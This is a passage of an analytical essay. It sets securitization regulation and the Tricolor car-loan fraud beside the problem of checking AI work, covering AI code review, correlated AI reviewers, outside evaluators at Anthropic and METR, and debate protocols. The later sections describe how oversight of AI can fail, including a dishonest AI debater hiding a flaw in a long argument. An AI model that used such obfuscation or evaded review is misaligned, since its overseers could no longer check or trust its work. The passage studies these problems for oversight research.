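When the SEC (2014) overhauled Regulation AB, its disclosure rules for these securities, it required issuers to publish a standard, machine-readable record for each loan. The requirement covers registered deals backed by home loans, commercial property loans, car loans and leases, or other debt securities. A home loan can require up to 270 data points, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Requests Comment on RMBS and Harmonization of the “Asset-Backed Security” Definition* (2025). For a deal the size of GSAMP, that would be more than a million entries.

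The revision also gave investors more time to study a deal before buying. It stopped using credit ratings to decide which issuers could use a faster registration process. Issuers that use this process must now appoint an independent reviewer. If late payments pass a set level and investors vote for a review, the reviewer checks troubled loans against the promises in the contract.

| Requirement | Registered deals | Rated private deals | Unrated private deals |
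|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer reviews the pool (Rule 193) | Yes | No | No |
| Issuer or underwriter publishes outside findings (Rule 15Ga-2) | If rated | Yes | No |
| Outside reviewer signs a form (Rule 17g-10) | If rated | Yes | No |
| Issuer publishes data on each loan (Regulation AB) | For the main types of loan | No | No |

Some evidence suggests that publishing loan data improves lending. From January 2013, the European Central Bank required banks to report standard data on each loan in the securitizations they used as collateral to borrow from it. Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2017), in *Enhancing Loan Quality through Transparency*, found that securitized loans made under this regime defaulted less often and caused smaller losses when they did default. Other changes in the European economy could explain part of the improvement, but it was larger at banks that reported more and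 better data, which suggests that the reporting had an effect. European Union law has since required standard loan-level reports for private deals too.

*Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities* (Neilson, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the data disclosed under the American rule helped investors and rating agencies judge the bonds better. Neither study shows that investors can detect loan records that a lender has falsified.

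### The waterfall as a computer program

An investor with good loan data still has to work out what each tranche will pay. Issuers describe the waterfall in legal English, which a firm such as Intex has to turn into software before anyone can run it.

The SEC (2010) proposed that issuers file the waterfall as a program in Python, a free, widely used programming language. Investors would run the program with the loan data, as Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Proposes Waterfall Computer Program for ABS issues* describes. They could enter their own assumptions about interest rates and loan performance and see what their tranches would receive. An investor who doubted the rating agency's forecast could, for example, test the effect of a fall in house prices.

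One computer scientist, in a comment letter headed *File Number S7-08-10* (2010), called the plan an excellent idea in concept but thought that Python met only some of the requirements. The securitization industry was much more hostile. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *Taking the Plunge* (2010), warned that the program would be difficult and costly to write and would expose issuers to lawsuits. For example, if the program calculated a $10 million payment to a tranche in some scenario but the contract provided for $8 million, investors who had relied on the program would have a grievance.

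That risk is a reason to decide in advance whether the program or the contract prevails if they conflict. It is a weaker reason to have no program, because investors who used Intex were already relying on someone's translation of the contract.

The SEC left the program out of its 2014 rules but did not drop the proposal. In April 2015, SEC staff met representatives of Intex to discuss it. The papers from the meeting include a critique by the law professor Ryan Bubb (2015), *The SEC's Waterfall Software Development Proposal*, which uses the proposal as a case study of the need for better cost-benefit analysis. Intex had a commercial interest, since the proposal would have given investors free access to something Intex sold. The SEC does not seem to have revived the proposal since.

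### A rule with no mortgage deals to cover

Nobody has sold a registered private-label mortgage bond since the SEC adopted the 2014 rules, according to Dechert's *SEC Solicits Input on RMBS Disclosure and Registration Requirements* (2025). Issuers use Rule 144A instead, so the requirement to publish up to 270 data points on each home loan has never produced a public record for a new deal. In 2010 the SEC also proposed information requirements for private offerings, which would have made disclosure harder to avoid, but it left them out of the final rules.

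Mayer Brown's *SEC Seeks Input on Modernizing RMBS Disclosure Requirements and Enhancements to ABS* (2025) describes issuers' complaints that the data requirements are too burdensome and involve private information. Even without a name, the size, date and approximate location of a mortgage may be enough to identify the borrower from public property records.

But the rules can't be the whole explanation. *Concept Release on RMBS Disclosures and ABS Definition* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, dates the last public offering to 2013, before the SEC adopted the rules. Issuers may have been reacting to the 2010 proposal, or they may have found that they could sell all their bonds privately.

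In September 2025 the SEC published a concept release, a document that asks for comments before the agency decides whether to propose new rules. Its 39 questions include whether to reduce the data required on each home loan. The SEC (2025) hopes to bring more deals into the registered market. A 2019 request for comments produced no new rules, and the 2014 requirements appear to remain in force in late 2026. A shorter list of data points would give investors less than the current rule requires, but if it persuaded anyone to register a deal, investors would get more data than they get under the rule now.

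### Tricolor

The collapse of Tricolor, a Texas company that sold cars on credit to people with poor credit histories or none, tested these rules on a much simpler product than a CDO. Banks including JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third lent to Tricolor against its new car loans until it had enough of them for a bond deal. Tricolor then repaid the banks with money from the bond sale, and the cycle began again, as Octus explains in *Tricolor Implosion Creates First-of-Its-Kind Auto Loan Securitization Litigation With Industrywide Implications* (2026).

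Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025. It had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral to lenders and investors but had only $1.4 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, 2025). Prosecutors allege that executives pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered the records of nearly worthless loans to make them look sound. The SEC (2026) filed a civil case in August 2026, alleging that some of the loans pledged twice were in bond deals. Investors were still owed more than $945 million on Tricolor's bonds when it failed.

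Two former finance executives pleaded guilty in December 2025, and Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse* reports that the former chief operating officer pleaded guilty later. The trial of the founder, Daniel Chu, was set for October 19, 2026. Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case* reports that he was still asking the judge to exclude evidence in September.

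Investors noticed nothing until September 2025. The rating agency KBRA had upgraded some of Tricolor's bonds that May, reasoning that their cushions against losses had grown. One junior tranche fell from about 106 cents on the dollar on the morning of September 8 to about 12 cents two days later, according to S&P Global (2025).

Tricolor sold its bonds under Rule 144A, so Rule 193 and the loan-level data requirement did not apply, but Rule 15Ga-2 did. Tricolor Auto Receivables 2 LLC published an outside reviewer's findings in its *Form ABS-15G* (2024) in January 2024, about 20 months before the bankruptcy.

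In car-loan deals, these findings often come from accountants who carry out a list of steps agreed with the client. CPS Auto Receivables Trust 2024-C's *Form ABS-15G*, filed by another lender, is one example. A typical step is to compare the data on a sample of loans with the lender's own files. This can catch a mistyped balance but not a loan pledged twice, because that loan's file is genuine and matches the data both times.

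Suppose a lender pledges the same 10,000 loans to a bank and to a bond deal, and each side checks a random 10%. Each reviewer finds 1,000 genuine loans. About 100 loans are in both samples, but neither reviewer has any reason to be suspicious unless they compare lists. Checking every file would not help if each reviewer saw only one list. The obstacle is opacity rather than computation, since a computer with both lists could match all 10,000 vehicle numbers almost instantly.

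The records that emerged after Tricolor's bankruptcy fit this pattern. GlobalCapital's *Servicer view of 'largest Chapter 7 bankruptcy in history'* reports that Tricolor was thought to have made about 100,000 loans, but Vervent, which took over collecting the payments, found about 70,000. Mondaq's *Double Trouble in Tricolor*, citing Bloomberg, reports that about 29,000 active loans shared identifying details with other loans. If those 29,000 loans had each appeared twice, 70,000 real loans would have looked like 99,000.

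Wilmington Trust, the custodian for the bond deals, was supposed to confirm that it held the original contract and proof of title for each loan. An original contract can't be in two places, so this check should catch double pledging better than comparing data with a lender's files. A group of bondholders is suing Wilmington, alleging that it failed to do the check for years. Wilmington had not yet answered the claim when Octus described the case.

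The bondholders are also suing the three banks. They say that audits in 2022 and 2024 found that nearly half of the customers' payments went to the wrong lender's account and that late loans were wrongly reported. The banks reply that these were tangential discrepancies, that the fraud cost them money too, and that they did not have the duties of underwriters in a registered offering. If the bondholders are right about the audits, the banks, like Clayton's clients, had troubling findings that investors did not see. Rule 15Ga-2 may not have applied to those findings, because it covers reports on the assets behind a bond offering and not necessarily a bank's audit of its own borrower.

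The alleged fraud at Tricolor came to light through the monthly data. A junior analyst at the asset manager Waterfall first noticed that borrowers were supposedly making their payments but the amounts they owed were not falling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tricolor Founder Chu Charged With Alleged Fraud, DOJ Says*. The average loan in Tricolor's last deal was $20,943 at 16.9% interest, according to KBRA. Repaying that over five years takes about $519 a month, and the first payment should cut the debt by about $224, so a balance that stays the same month after month is a clear warning.

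Anyone with data on each loan could have run this test. If Tricolor had registered its deals, every investor would have had that data each month. Public data would have been less useful against double pledging, because it would have covered the bond deals but not the banks' credit lines.

In a recorded call in August 2025, Chu worried about what would happen "if they sent an auditor and they said, pull this up on your screen", which suggests he knew that this check would expose the problem. Since the bankruptcy, reviewers have raised the share of loan documents they check from as little as 10% in some deals to about 100%, according to Vervent's account in GlobalCapital. That should catch more missing contracts and altered records, but to catch loans pledged more than once, lenders also need to compare their lists. Risler's *Operational and Legal Risk in Securitization* (2025) points to the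 lack of a shared registry of vehicle numbers, and Business Law Today's *Seeing Red Flags in Tricolor* recommends searching for other lenders' claims and hiring an independent agent to confirm that each asset exists.

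## Rules for simpler structures

A CDO-squared would have been very hard to value even with better data on home loans, so regulators also acted on the products themselves. They banned some structures and made it cheaper for banks to hold others that are easier to analyse. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, calls the favoured kind "simple, transparent and comparable" (STC). The European Union's version, which has applied since 2019, is "simple, transparent and standardised" (STS).

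### What a deal needs to qualify

The Basel list, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), has 16 criteria for ordinary deals, and a deal must meet all of them.

The first group of rules is about the loans. They have to be similar enough that an investor doesn't need to analyse materially different legal or credit risks, so a pool would not normally mix car loans with mortgages, or combine loans from different legal systems. No loan may be in arrears when it enters the pool, and for most kinds of loan the borrower must have made at least one payment. The pool can't include borrowers whose credit scores indicate a significant risk of default. The lender must not have materially lowered its lending standards, or applied looser ones than it uses for loans it keeps. It also needs a track record with similar loans of at least five years for consumer lending and seven for other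 lending.

Nobody may trade the loans in the pool at their own discretion. Loans added later must meet fixed eligibility rules. The issuing company must acquire the loans through a real sale, which excludes credit default swaps, and the loans may not be securitizations themselves.

Other criteria require the contract to define the waterfall's order of payment in all circumstances. Junior holders may not receive money before senior holders receive the payments due to them. If the loans do badly enough to trip a trigger, the tranches must be repaid in order of seniority. The seller must give investors either a working model of the waterfall or enough information to build one. Swaps are allowed only as hedges against interest-rate and currency mismatches, under industry-standard contracts.

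An independent firm also has to check that the initial pool meets the eligibility rules, and the offering document has to disclose the results. The firm may use a representative sample. If it draws 299 loans at random from a pool of 20,000 and finds no breach, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the loans break the rules, but nearly 200 loans could still break them.

The EU's criteria follow the same pattern, with some differences.

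| | Basel STC | EU STS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest borrower, for the capital benefit | Usually 1% of the pool | 2% of the pool |
| Waterfall | A model, or the information to build one | A model |
| Synthetic deals | Excluded | Allowed if a bank is insuring loans on its own books |
| Who decides that a deal qualifies | Each investor | The originator and sponsor, who notify the EU markets regulator |

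Two deals from before the crisis show what the Basel criteria would have caught.

| Requirement | GSAMP 2006-NC2 | Abacus 2007-AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar loans | Probably passes, as a pool of US home loans from one lender | Fails, because the pool refers to mortgage bonds |
| Real sale of the loans | Passes | Fails, because it uses swaps |
| No borrower above 1% of the pool | Passes, since 1% is $8.8 million | Fails, since at least one of 90 bonds has to exceed 1% |
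| Creditworthy borrowers | Fails, because the loans are subprime | Fails for the loans behind the bonds |

GSAMP fails the criteria because of its borrowers, not its structure. The criteria don't limit the number of tranches, loan groups or pages, so even the 68-tranche deal in Ghent and colleagues' study could in principle count as simple if its loans were good enough.

### Who certifies a deal and who is liable

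Under the Basel rules, the seller supplies the information, and each investing bank must judge for itself whether the deal qualifies before claiming the lower capital requirement. The bank must also watch for later changes that would disqualify the deal.

In the EU, the originator and sponsor are jointly responsible for the declaration. They can pay an authorised outside firm to verify it, but this does not reduce their liability. The firm's fee may not depend on the result. National supervisors can fine them for a false declaration. Investors may rely on the declaration to some extent, but not mechanically.

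### What the label is worth on one senior tranche

Take the $100 million pool from the first section, whose senior tranche of $85 million loses money only after the pool has lost 15%. Let *K* be the capital a bank would need for the loans themselves, as a share of the pool. If *A* is above *K* and none of the loans is in arrears, the formula in the Basel Committee's *CRE41 Securitisation* (2019) requires this much capital per dollar of the tranche:

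*pK* · (e^(−(*A* − *K*)/(*pK*)) − e^(−(*D* − *K*)/(*pK*))) / (*D* − *A*)

*A* is again the pool loss at which the tranche starts to lose money, and *D* is the pool loss at which it has nothing left. *p* is a surcharge for the risks that slicing adds. It is 1 for an ordinary securitization, 1.5 for a re-securitization, and 0.5 for a labelled deal, as in CBUAE's *IX. Capital Treatment for STC Securitisation*, the version used in the United Arab Emirates.

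For business loans, *K* is 8%. The formula gives 3.9 cents per dollar, or $3.3 million for the tranche, when *p* is 1, and 0.8 cents, or $0.7 million, when *p* is 0.5. Banks must also apply minimums, called floors, which require them to treat a senior tranche as at least 15% as risky as an ordinary business loan. The floor is 10% if the deal has the label and 100% if it is a re-securitization. The table also includes a pool of safer home loans with a *K* of 2.8%.

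| Capital for the $85 million senior tranche | Business loans | Home loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary securitization | $3.3 million | $1.0 million |
| Labelled securitization | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Re-securitization with the same *K*, *A* and *D* | $6.8 million | $6.8 million |
| The same amount of loans, held directly | $6.8 million | $2.4 million |

If capital costs a bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the label saves it about 0.25% of the tranche's value a year on the business loans, but only 0.03% on the home loans. A bank might therefore pay more for a labelled tranche even if it thought the label gave it no information about risk. A price difference between labelled and unlabelled deals would not by itself show that the labelled ones were safer.

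### The ban on re-securitization

The EU went further than a capital charge and banned most securitizations of other securitizations. Deals from before 2019 could continue. Supervisors can permit new ones for a few purposes, such as winding up a failing bank, keeping it operating, or protecting investors when the underlying loans have gone bad. The United States has no such general ban.

The UK kept the ban after leaving the EU, and it turned out to cover some products that have little in common with CDO-squared. *CP2/26* (2026), a consultation paper from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, gives the example of mortgages with a guarantee that covers part of the loss. The guarantee splits the risk of each loan into tranches, so one such mortgage legally counts as a securitization, and a bank that pools several of them is re-securitizing.

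The PRA proposed to exempt these pools, along with pools of senior tranches. A bank that kept the first 10% of losses on several pools could combine the rest and securitize it again. The same firm has to be responsible for both layers, the loans have to be of one type, and only one extra round is allowed. When the bank calculates its capital requirements, it has to ignore the protection from the guarantee or from the senior position. These conditions exclude the CDOs of 2006, which combined thin middle tranches from many issuers. The final rules of November 2026 allow some simple re-securitizations but keep the wider ban, according to Financial News' *PRA and FCA ease securitisation rules, keep 5% retention* (2026).

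### Making the seller keep a share

In DeMarzo's theory, a seller chooses to keep a stake to show that the loans are good. EU and UK law require the seller to keep a stake of at least 5% but let the seller choose its form. These forms expose the seller to very different losses. Suppose the $100 million pool loses $3 million.

| What the seller keeps | Seller's loss |
|---|---|
| The first $5 million of losses | $3 million |
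| The first $2 million of losses and $3 million spread across the rest ("L-shaped") | About $2 million |
| 5% of every tranche | $0.15 million |

The UK added the L-shaped form in 2026. One respondent objected that it could lower the quality of the risk that sellers keep, and the PRA replied that the risk already differs from one form to another. The PRA is right that this form is no weaker than the slice of every tranche, which was already legal. But the table also shows that a 5% stake can do little to deter a seller, who could easily earn more than $0.15 million from putting poor loans into the pool. Another permitted form, keeping a random 5% of the loans, has the same weakness, though it stops the seller from choosing which loans to keep.

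In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act also set a 5% minimum, but the exemptions cover much of the market. Regulators first proposed to exempt only mortgages with strict terms, including a 20% down payment. Their final rule, issued in 2014, exempted all "qualified mortgages", a category from consumer law that requires no minimum down payment. Guarantees from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac satisfy the rule while the companies remain under government control. In 2018 the LSTA won a court ruling that exempted most managers of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs of corporate loans. The court held that a manager who buys loans on the open market has never owned them and so has nothing to "retain".

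UK rules had barred British banks and insurers from buying collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) in which nobody kept a 5% stake. The Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to let them buy these CLOs if the manager's interests match theirs in some other way.

An exception for bad loans is easier to defend. If a bank sells loans with a face value of $100 million for $40 million, a stake of 5% of the face value is $5 million, an eighth of what the loans are worth. The European Union (2021) amended its rules to base the stake on the discounted value, which would reduce it to $2 million here.

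### How the market has developed

*Securitisation exposures surge 80% at European banks as risk density falls* (Buttle, 2026) reports that European banks' securitization holdings grew by 80% in the four years to 2026, while the risk-weighted total that determines their capital requirements grew by 52%. The average risk weight therefore fell by about 16%. Synthetic positions more than doubled. The banks may have moved into safer tranches or become better at finding tranches with low capital requirements. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

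The best evidence on loan performance is still Billio and colleagues' finding that deals meeting the EU criteria had fewer late payments. Even if better loans explain this rather than simpler structures, a label that attracts better loans is useful to buyers.

European firms can no longer create a CDO-squared without a supervisor's permission, and the capital charge removes much of its appeal to banks elsewhere. A bank holding the top tranche now needs at least five times as much capital as the pre-crisis US rules required for a AAA tranche.

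### Objections to the label

A label that lowers capital requirements could lead buyers to stop checking, as ratings did. In 2005 supervisors told investors not to rely solely on ratings, with little result, so the usual answer, that the law still requires investors to do their own analysis, may not prevent this. A better answer is that an outsider can mostly check the facts behind a label, such as whether the pool contains other securitizations, while a AAA rating rested on a forecast. However, banks save the most capital on deals that only just qualify, so arrangers have a reason to aim for the minimum.

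Complying with the rules is also complicated, because an investor has to work through the criteria as well as analyse the deal. Haldane and Madouros made a similar complaint about bank capital rules in general. Industry respondents told the PRA that due diligence requirements made up 30% of start-up costs for an investor entering the market.

The criteria also can't ensure that a lender's records are accurate. Tricolor's bonds would have failed the criteria because of the borrowers' poor credit, but a deal from a lender with creditworthy customers could pass even if the lender had pledged the same car loans twice. A pool of sound mortgages from one country is also still exposed to a fall in that country's house prices. Requiring similar loans makes a pool easier to analyse but somewhat less diversified.

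### The European reforms

In June 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rules. The Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on October 21, 2026. They still have to approve the final text, which will probably take effect in the second quarter of 2027, according to *EU Securitization Reform Gains Momentum* (Hintze, 2026).

The agreement creates a "resilient" category of low-risk positions with lower capital requirements. According to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market* (2026), it also puts the firms that verify STS deals under EU-level supervision and lets insurers take part in labelled synthetic deals. The Parliament's lead negotiator had warned that the new category would add complexity. A&O Shearman's *EU securitisation reform* reports that the negotiator wanted to drop it for traditional deals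 and treat every senior STS tranche as resilient.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade group, complained that the capital floors in an earlier draft took too little account of risk. In the home-loan example, the formula alone would treat the ordinary senior tranche as only about 0.5% as risky as a business loan, so the 15% floor sets the entire requirement. But a model at UBS also showed almost no risk in the bank's senior tranches, and a floor protects against that kind of mistake.

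Lawyers cited by Hintze expect issuers to have at least 35% fewer mandatory data fields to report. They also expect totals to replace individual records more often for pools of very many small debts, such as credit card balances. The Council of the EU argued that investors' checks should focus on features that can materially affect a deal, without generic or duplicate tasks. Cutting data fields that nobody uses is reasonable, but cutting useful ones is risky, since loans improved most at the banks that reported more and better data to the European Central Bank.

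The UK has moved faster. On November 25, 2026, the PRA published final rules and the Financial Conduct Authority published near-final rules. The regulators expect these to save the industry about £168 million over a decade. The changes to investors' due diligence start on January 1, 2027. In February, the PRA proposed to stop requiring investors to run stress tests, keep written monitoring procedures or show on request that they understood a deal. They would still need a "comprehensive and thorough understanding" of it. The PRA argued that long lists of required checks add cost without necessarily improving understanding. But Citigroup and UBS believed they understood their tranches, and a stress test or a supervisor's questions might have shown that they didn't.

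The PRA also ended mandatory reporting to repositories, the central databases of securitization records. It had heard that investors rarely used them and preferred getting data from the seller or a commercial provider. Eight respondents supported the change. One objected that repositories let investors and regulators compare deals, and another said they could help detect fraud and double pledging. The PRA replied that the benefits no longer justified the cost. In a case like Tricolor, a repository would not have shown the loans pledged to banks. It could have revealed a loan pledged to two bond deals, but only if both records identified the loan the same way and somebody compared them.

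## Checking AI work that overseers cannot follow

Regulators could make securitizations easier to check by banning the hardest structures. People who use AI are less able to rule out work that is hard to check, because they often want AI for work they could not do themselves, or could not do as fast. An AI system can write code faster than its users can read it, or produce a proof that specialists need weeks to understand. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the work, based only on what they can check.

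Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Developers also need these methods during training, because they often train a model by rewarding the answers people prefer. If people can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, training rewards both.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this comparison and rejects it. Structured products offer a broader comparison, because each task a CDO buyer faced has a rough counterpart in checking AI work.

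| Task with a structured product | Counterpart with AI work | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Check the loan files | Review code or other output | One serious error may matter more than the average quality |
| Estimate how often loans default together | Estimate how often AI reviewers miss the same errors | Overseers can test reviewers on known errors |
| Trace a CDO-squared to its loans | Trace a result back through an AI system's earlier steps | Overseers can have every step recorded |
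| Find out who chose the assets | Find out who sets an assessor's scope and can edit the report | The developer may know more than the AI system reveals |
| Decide how much checking is worth | Decide which work needs a human reviewer | AI can do some of the checking cheaply |
| Look for a hidden group of bad assets | Look for the flaw in a long argument | Perhaps nobody knows where the flaw is |

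### Reviewing code that AI writes

Programmers usually submit their changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company set the target in June 2025 and reached it in April 2026, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

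The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests that received | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

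For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from about 39 to 65, but human review grew much more slowly than the code.

Even at the end, people looked at a far larger share of the work than Clayton did when it sampled 10% to 20% of a loan pool. But an approval without a comment doesn't show how closely the reviewer read the code. Clayton's grades at least separated loans that had passed from loans the client had waived.

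The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Mortgage lenders had similarly reassuring figures while house prices were rising, because a borrower in trouble could often sell or refinance.

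The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with public AI projects. Among pull requests that showed no sign of AI, about 80% were formally reviewed by someone other than the person who wrote them. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few highly active people.

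The paper calls some contributors fleet operators, a name that suggests people running many AI systems at once. The share of their work that was reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30%. Even in early 2024, they had less of their work reviewed than other contributors.

### Samples, chains and layers of reviewers

Spot-checking AI work has the same weakness as sampling loan files, and it can be less informative. A mortgage bond can absorb some bad loans, but a single security hole may let an attacker into a computer system. If an AI system makes 10,000 changes and five open such holes, a random check of 10% of the changes has a 59% chance of missing all five.

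The overseer has one advantage over mortgage buyers, who could lose a batch of loans to a less careful buyer if they rejected it. If the sample is bad, he can reject the whole batch and have the AI system redo it.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, pose a further problem because each step relies on the ones before it, much as CDO ratings relied on the ratings of the bonds inside. If a task has 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, there is an 18% chance of at least one error. At 99.8%, the chance is 33%. An overseer who reads only the agent's final summary may see no sign of an error at step 12.

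In this example, doubling each step's error rate nearly doubles the chance of a flawed result. Layers of reviewers are more sensitive to such changes, for the same reason that a CDO-squared was more sensitive than a mortgage bond. The next table shows the share of serious errors that get past one, two and three AI reviewers.

| Assumption | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
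| Each misses 10% of errors, independently | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Each misses 20% of errors, independently | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| All miss the same 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Eight times as many errors get past all three reviewers if each is twice as likely to miss an error, and a hundred times as many if the reviewers share the same blind spots. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar material, could well share blind spots, so a company can't safely multiply their error rates.

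Overseers have a better chance of measuring how often two reviewers miss the same error than the rating agencies had of measuring default correlation, because overseers don't have to wait for a recession to get data. They can insert known errors into old work and count how many both reviewers miss. The result will still mislead them if the inserted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers, according to He and colleagues.

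### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders judging whether an AI system is safe depend partly on information that only its developer has. Clayton's clients kept its reports and chose which loans it reviewed. Anthropic has had similar powers over outside assessors, but its terms changed in October 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under the older terms on October 20. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to small changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Readers know this because the review describes the terms at the top.

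Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced the newer terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its own results. The company said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

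In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

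OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes another arrangement, in which outside teams test early versions of a model before its release. Each team uses its own methods to study a particular question about what the model can do. OpenAI has done this since it launched GPT-4, and the subjects for GPT-5 included deception and cyberattacks.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | What the client or developer could do with the report |
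|---|---|---|
| Clayton's loan reviews | Files that the client selected | Keep it private |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or remove any part |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Remove non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

The newer terms are clearly better than Clayton's. Investors in 2006 usually didn't know that a bank had waived failing grades, while METR's readers know that evidence is missing. METR has also published a conclusion that differed from Anthropic's. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

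Readers still have to take the reasoning behind that conclusion partly on trust, as bond buyers did with ratings. Gyges, writing before the October announcement, doubts that METR deserves this trust. He argues that it has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that its access depends on Anthropic's permission. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal powers that the bank can't take away.

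He identifies a real weakness in Amodei's comparison, but legal powers and more staff do not guarantee a good result. The OCC had both at Citibank and still misjudged the bank's promises to buy CDO paper, partly because its examiners relied on credit ratings. METR's team would make a similar mistake if it relied on Anthropic's own summaries when it could examine the underlying records.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

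Better access would not be enough if the assessor could not follow the work. One proposal is to have a second AI system point out the problems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two systems to argue about a question in short statements while a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information.

In a debate between AI systems, the judge does not have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large pull request. The reviewing system claims that a function gives the wrong answer for a certain input. The system that wrote the code explains the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step that relies on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version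 of the library the company uses, which the judge can look up.

If each round of debate halves the part in dispute, ten rounds are enough to narrow a 1,024-step argument to one step. But the objecting debater has to know which half contains the error.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described testing debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

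Factoring is a simple example. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two different primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. He divides the numbers from two up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but his opponent can't tell which without factoring the number. If the opponent picks a range at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false claim.

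An honest debater can be in almost the same position. Suppose his conclusion is correct but depends on 1,000 steps, and his opponent insists that one of them is wrong without saying which. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it and another who suspects an error but hasn't identified it. Almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest argument is correct, as is every step in the honest one.

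Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain why its test is easier to check than a search for factors. They found no such clue in their physics debates, where honest arguments were also long. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to decide correctly.

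*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's calculation may be short even when the version a human judge could check is far too long to write out. For example, if the checkable version needed the square of the number of steps, a calculation with a million steps would need a trillion.

The problem of obfuscated arguments resembles the one in the tampering theorem, where a buyer can't find bad assets that the seller has hidden across many pools. But the seller knows where they are and could tell the buyer. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows where the flaw is, so neither could reveal it even if both were honest.

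Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on a debate if the argument is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. A robust argument is like a senior tranche with a large cushion, which a few defaults can't harm. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions fit neither case.

### Prover-estimator debate

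Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to reduce the problem by giving the second debater an easier job. The first debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks the answer into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that claim into smaller ones. This continues until a person can judge the claim that remains.

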